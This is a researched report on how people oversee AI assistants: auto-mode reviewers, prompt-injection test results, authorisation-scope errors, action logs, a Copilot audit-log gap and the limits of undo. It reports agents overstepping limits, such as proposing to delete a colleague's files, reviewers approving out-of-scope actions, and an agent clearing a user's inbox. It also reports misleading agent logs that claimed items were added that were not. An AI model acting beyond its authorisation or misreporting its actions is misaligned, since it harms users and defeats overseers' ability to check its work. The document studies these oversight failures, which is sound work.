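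Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. Auto mode could have made only a small difference for Anthropic's latest models, because they resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks without a reviewer. The difference was larger in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and just under 6% with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. Willison asked for more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem.

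Even without an attacker, an agent can overstep while trying to help. Anthropic's March figures include 52 real cases from its own staff's sessions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the cases were included because an employee refused the action, so careful people do catch things that matter. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found many more misses when they tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous instructions.

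### Predicting what the user would say

Software could also learn from a user's past answers and stop asking questions it can answer for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 200 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with tools for travel, banking, health and other purposes. They then trained a system to predict each person's answers from their earlier answers and those of similar people.

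The system correctly predicted whether people would agree to share 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. People had agreed in 69% of cases, so always predicting "yes" would have scored 69%, which makes the 85.1% less impressive. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the system scored 66.9%, slightly below that baseline. With answers to one to four earlier queries, it scored 77.7%.

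The system predicted consent in 15% of the cases where the person had refused. These mistakes are worse than needless questions, which waste a few seconds, because nobody can take back a passport number once a travel site has it. Wu and colleagues suggest that users may need to decide the less certain cases themselves. They also trained and tested the system only on "always share" and "never share" answers, so the 85% leaves out the cases where participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which were probably the hardest to predict.

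A system could perfectly predict what a user would approve and still make a bad decision. Many participants agreed to share data that the task didn't need, especially when they wrongly believed it was necessary. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. A system trained on the testers' decisions in Anthropic's experiment would have learned to approve dangerous commands.

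### Which Sam?

Some errors get past both user confirmation and automatic review because the deciding fact isn't shown in either. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to remove old experiment files connected with certain tickets. The user means only their own files but doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

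The three reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger models didn't reliably help, as one would expect if the necessary information was missing.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. On the same actions, the reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also wrongly blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no actions outside them in 384 runs, so a clear instruction at the start was more effective than any reviewer. But the added sentences came from the test's answer key, and a real user would have to foresee the problem to write one.

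Stated limits aren't always enough either. Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. Sending a budget to the wrong colleague could easily seem small or reversible too.

Suppose a user types "send Sam the new budget" and has two Sams in their contacts, one in finance and one at the supplier. To an automatic reviewer, a message to either Sam looks like an ordinary message to a known contact. The user knows which Sam they meant, but the prompt "Send budget to Sam?" doesn't show which one the assistant chose. A prompt with the full name and company would let the user check. The reviewer could help by requiring confirmation only when the name matches more than one contact.

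A trial with real email could test whether people would still read that question after weeks of use. Volunteers would be randomly assigned to three groups and let an assistant draft and send their email for two months. In the first group, the user would approve every outgoing message. In the second, an automatic reviewer would decide alone whether to send each one. In the third, the reviewer would ask the user only when it couldn't confirm the recipient, the attachment or an amount from the mailbox.

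The researchers would occasionally insert an error into a message and hold the message back so that the mistake reached no one. Some errors would be visible from the mailbox, such as a total taken from the older invoice, while others would be recognisable only to the user, such as a message addressed to a plausible but incorrect contact named Sam. The researchers would also count the good messages that each arrangement blocked or delayed, and measure the time people spent answering. They would need about 385 errors of each kind in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 60%, and more if several errors went to the same person.

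The automatic reviewer would probably do best on the old invoice but catch few of the messages addressed to the wrong Sam. The most important result would be how many of those messages the third group caught in the final week. If people still caught most of them, companies would have good reason to keep asking that one question. If people had started approving them as readily as the testers approved dangerous commands, the mailbox would need a way to hold or recall a message after the user had approved it.

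## Do action logs and undo let people catch errors afterwards?

Delaying a message helps only if someone finds the mistake before it is sent, and users may approve a message without noticing the mistake in it. They eventually have to review what the assistant did. How much they can find and correct depends on what the software recorded, how soon they look, and whether anyone else has already acted on the mistake.

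### Three uses for a record

A record of an assistant's actions can help a user check one task, such as last night's tidy-up, or help someone repair a mistake they already know about. It can also help an organisation with an audit, for example to find out months later who read a confidential file.

Noticing mistakes, auditing and repair may require different records. The user needs a short account in which a mistake stands out. An auditor needs a complete one that neither the employee nor the assistant can edit. Repair requires a copy of what was there before the change. A log entry such as "budget updated at 03:12" might satisfy an auditor, but it doesn't show the user that the figure is wrong, and nobody can restore the old figure from it.

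*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) also considers people who never used the assistant. A colleague who received a wrong total needs to see the action that affected them, who is responsible for it and how to get it corrected, but not the whole log, which may contain private mail. The paper therefore recommends separate views of the same record for different readers.

They also examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described traces or monitoring, but only two clearly described a way to recover from a mistake, and only one a way for an affected person to challenge an action. One person did most of the coding, and the products may have features that the documents don't explain. But a larger survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), similarly found that only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back an agent's changes.

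### What a useful entry holds

Shi and DiFranzo point out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient or who can retract it. A useful entry would cover what the assistant read, changed and sent, on whose instruction, and whether the user can reverse it. For the supplier's invoices, it might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Contents |
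| --- | --- |
| Read | Invoice for $4,800 (Monday); invoice for $4,300 (Tuesday) |
| Changed | Archived Tuesday's invoice; changed the budget line from blank to $4,800 |
| Sent | "The budget is up to date", to four people |
| Instruction | "Tidy my inbox, update the shared budget and tell the team" |
| Assumption | Tuesday's invoice duplicates Monday's |
| Reversible? | Archiving: yes. Budget: yes, but check for later edits. Message: no, send a correction |

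Ordinary program code could fill in most of the log entry, because that code opens the messages and changes the budget. The model would have to supply the assumption, and may fail to identify it as one.

But the assistant archived 46 messages, and 46 entries of this length would fill many pages. Designers have to decide what to leave out, and Microsoft researchers have tested several ways of doing so.

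### Checking the ordinary trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, ran three studies of traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. All three studies used Magentic-UI, the prototype that lets users edit its plans and approve its actions.

In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in one of nine for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes and ten of twelve for the aquarium.

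In the failed pizza order, the log misled the participant, who had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. It listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A log of attempted actions can't replace checking the result. For an assistant in an inbox, each entry should at least link to the current version of the message or budget line.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

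Many participants looked only at the final answer, or read further only when something in it seemed odd. They found the full trace long and repetitive, and one said that after missing a point "it's hard for me to go back".

Action logs are long partly because they include mistakes the agent has already corrected. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while browsing the web and editing documents and spreadsheets. The agents recovered from 725 of them, about half, without help. Someone reading a full log therefore has to separate the errors that still matter from a similar number that no longer do.

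### Three shorter designs

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. Participants saw an answer the agent had produced and decided whether it was correct, with the full trace still available. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the first study.

The flowchart showed the agent's steps as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design was a short written justification with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots. The specification was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

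| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took longest. Each design had its own questions, so some of the difference may be because some designs had easier questions.

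People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Judging an answer by the process works when the agent has chosen a bad method or skipped a step. One participant found an error because the flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and a summary of the steps won't show that mistake.

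Leaving out the agent's process also caused problems. Participants using the specification went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation design. Some complained that the checklist seemed disconnected from what the agent had done.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The third study showed the specification and the trace on one screen, and clicking a requirement led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes for each answer.

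| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages relative to the ordinary variation in the results. For the time taken, a difference of 41 seconds divided by a standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives 0.67, which a correction for small samples reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means the new display was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

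The intervals are wide because the study was small. The interval for time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence barely excludes it.

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers than with the ordinary trace.

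The display may have raised confidence because it put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting. The researchers added the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when that account was wrong. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were similarly confident about code whose errors they had missed. With an email assistant, such confidence does further harm, because a user who feels sure that the budget is right has no reason to recheck it while there is still time to fix it.

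These participants knew their job was to find mistakes, and they spent nearly four minutes on each answer. At that rate, someone whose assistant does ten jobs a day would spend almost 40 minutes checking them. But the participants were checking facts about unfamiliar places, whereas people know their own suppliers. The list of assumptions looks like the most promising part of the design for email, since the inbox's owner could judge an entry like "treated Tuesday's invoice as a duplicate" in seconds. In a real product, though, software would have to write that list.

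### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Organisations face a different problem, because an audit can miss errors if the log is incomplete. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, describes finding on 4 July 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without the file appearing in the audit log. He noticed unreliable entries while testing a product that relied on the log, so the gap could arise without anyone trying to hide anything.

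Korman describes the log as empty. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a narrower fault, in which the audit event omitted the file's name. The difference matters little to an investigator, because an entry with no file name shows that an employee used Copilot but not that they read, for example, a salary list.

Korman reported the fault to Microsoft at once, and Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. In a later test by Office 365 for IT Pros, the audit record included the files Copilot had used.

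The dispute was about whether to tell customers. On 14 August Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to do so. In messages that Korman quotes, Microsoft said it would not give the fault a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities, because it had rated the fault "important", one level below "critical". It had also said that customers didn't need to do anything because the fix would reach them automatically.

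Korman accepts that withholding the number fits Microsoft's policy for faults with that rating, but argues that customers still needed to know. Companies use these logs to investigate data theft, to comply with health-privacy law and as evidence in lawsuits. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, who founded an AI start-up, described the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix. Korman has the better argument, because even though customers had nothing to install, a company investigating a leak from that year could wrongly conclude from the log that nobody had used Copilot to read a file.

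Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, had failed to log four kinds of administrative change, including changes to how an agent checks who is using it. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October 2025, but in later tests Copilot Studio again failed to log two of these kinds of change some of the time. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they couldn't reproduce the problem.

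More complete logs can also create legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a law firm's warning that if a record shows Copilot consulted a file, the other side in a lawsuit could demand to see that file. Even a perfect audit log would have done little to help the owner of the inbox, because it would have shown that the assistant opened both invoices without indicating that it had misunderstood one of them.

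### What undo can restore

Once someone has found a mistake, the next step is to reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were:

- The software has a full record of the earlier state.
- The person or agent undoing the action can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it.

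A log may meet only the first requirement. In the inbox job, the archived invoice meets all three, but the budget figure and the message to the team no longer meet the third once a colleague has read or used them.

When exact restoration is impossible, the user may still be able to make up for the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. Common actions in email, documents and phones fall roughly into these groups:

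| What the assistant did | What the user can do later |
| --- | --- |
| Archived or labelled a message | Reverse it fully |
| Moved a message or photo to the trash | Restore it until the software empties the trash |
| Edited a shared document | Restore an earlier version, taking care with later edits |
| Silenced the phone | Turn the sound back on, though any missed calls stay missed |
| Bought something | Cancel or return it, perhaps at a cost |
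| Sent a message or shared a file | Send a correction or withdraw access, though people may already have read it |

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use. Most only read information. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 31 as fully restorable and 115 as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals.

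In Anthropic's sample of about a million actions by agents built on its models, 0.8% appeared irreversible, a much smaller share. Both results can be right, because agents have many tools for irreversible actions but spend most of their time reading and editing. Nearly half of Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, and Claude classified the actions. Even at 0.8%, an assistant that takes 300 actions a day would take two or three irreversible ones, and one that mainly sends email would probably take more.

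Undo works best in programming. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that saves a snapshot at every step that changes files, so a single command can restore them. Undo is harder in email and calendars because many changes involve other people.

An undo button should show users what it can't reverse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log with a button beside each reversible action and, where undo is impossible, a clear notice with the best alternative, such as a follow-up email. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a preview that shows which steps a rollback would restore and marks the effects it can't reverse. Without such a preview, a user might press "undo all", see the budget restored, and forget that the team still has the wrong figure.

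### When undo erases someone else's work

Restoring an old version of a document from its version history can do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, then simulated another person changing the file before the agent's edit was reversed.

Restoring the whole saved file erased the later work every time. A more careful method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. The best method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. This worked when that edit and the later change were in separate paragraphs, but when both were on the same line, the method stopped and left the decision to a person.

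A similar test used Git, which programmers use to keep versions of their code. A colleague saved a change after the agent had made its own, and a command meant to undo the agent's work instead removed the colleague's change from the current version and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, but someone who saw something disappear after pressing "undo" might easily have believed the problem was solved.

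Suppose the assistant enters a wrong figure of $4,800 in the shared budget, and an hour later a colleague adds three expenses. Restoring last night's version would remove the expenses along with the error. The user would do better to correct only the wrong figure, which is easy after an hour but much harder after a week of other people's edits and totals.

Some lost work has no saved version to restore. Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved writing. Reopening the tab restored plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. An agent that closes a tab to tidy up could therefore destroy a draft, and the log would show only that it had closed a tab. These were small tests with made-up files on desktop computers, so they show how undo can fail but not how often.

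### How soon someone has to notice

Email programs that offer "undo send" hold each message for a short time after the user clicks send. This lets a user who spots a typo right away stop the email from going out, but it doesn't help if an assistant sends the email while the user is asleep.

A longer hold gives the user more time but delays every message. If the user checks the assistant's activity once a day and the assistant may send a message at any hour, the check would fall within a 30-second hold for one message in 2,880, within a one-hour hold for 4% of messages, and within a 12-hour hold for half. If the user spots errors only as often as the participants in the last trace study, who caught 13 of 24, even the 12-hour hold would stop only about 27% of the bad messages. It would be better to start the countdown when the user next opens their mail, and to hold only messages that contain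 an amount, an attachment or an unfamiliar recipient.

Users usually have more time to recover deleted mail. When an agent began clearing out Summer Yue's inbox, she saw it happening and ran to her computer. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot showing a command to move old messages to the trash. Mail services generally let people restore messages from the trash for a while, so someone who noticed the loss that evening might still have recovered them, but might not have been able to months later.

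All of this depends on people opening the record, and there appear to be no published figures on how often users of AI assistants do. The nearest evidence comes from older logs that show people what a company has stored about them. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Almost half didn't know that the company kept their recordings permanently and that they could review them, and only a quarter had ever reviewed any.

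Google's My Activity page lists a person's searches, videos and other activity. *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (Farke, Balash and colleagues, 2021) asked 153 people to spend two minutes looking at their own. Only 36% had visited the page before, according to *Users' Activity Logs* (Alashwali, 2026). Many were surprised by how much Google had stored, but on average participants became less concerned about it, and only a quarter planned to use Google's products differently. A clearer record also mainly made people more comfortable in the trace study.

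People may take more interest in a list of an assistant's purchases and sent messages than in these logs, which record what a company collected. Some of the 30 Google users whose interviews Alashwali analysed did find their history useful, but they went to it because they already knew something was missing, such as a website they had closed by mistake.

A silent error gives the user no such reason to look, although another person sometimes points it out. If the assistant had recorded too little for the supplier, the supplier would probably have complained. But it recorded $500 too much, and the supplier may not notice or mention an overpayment. The corrected invoice could stay in the archive for months after the money was paid, even though the user could easily restore it.
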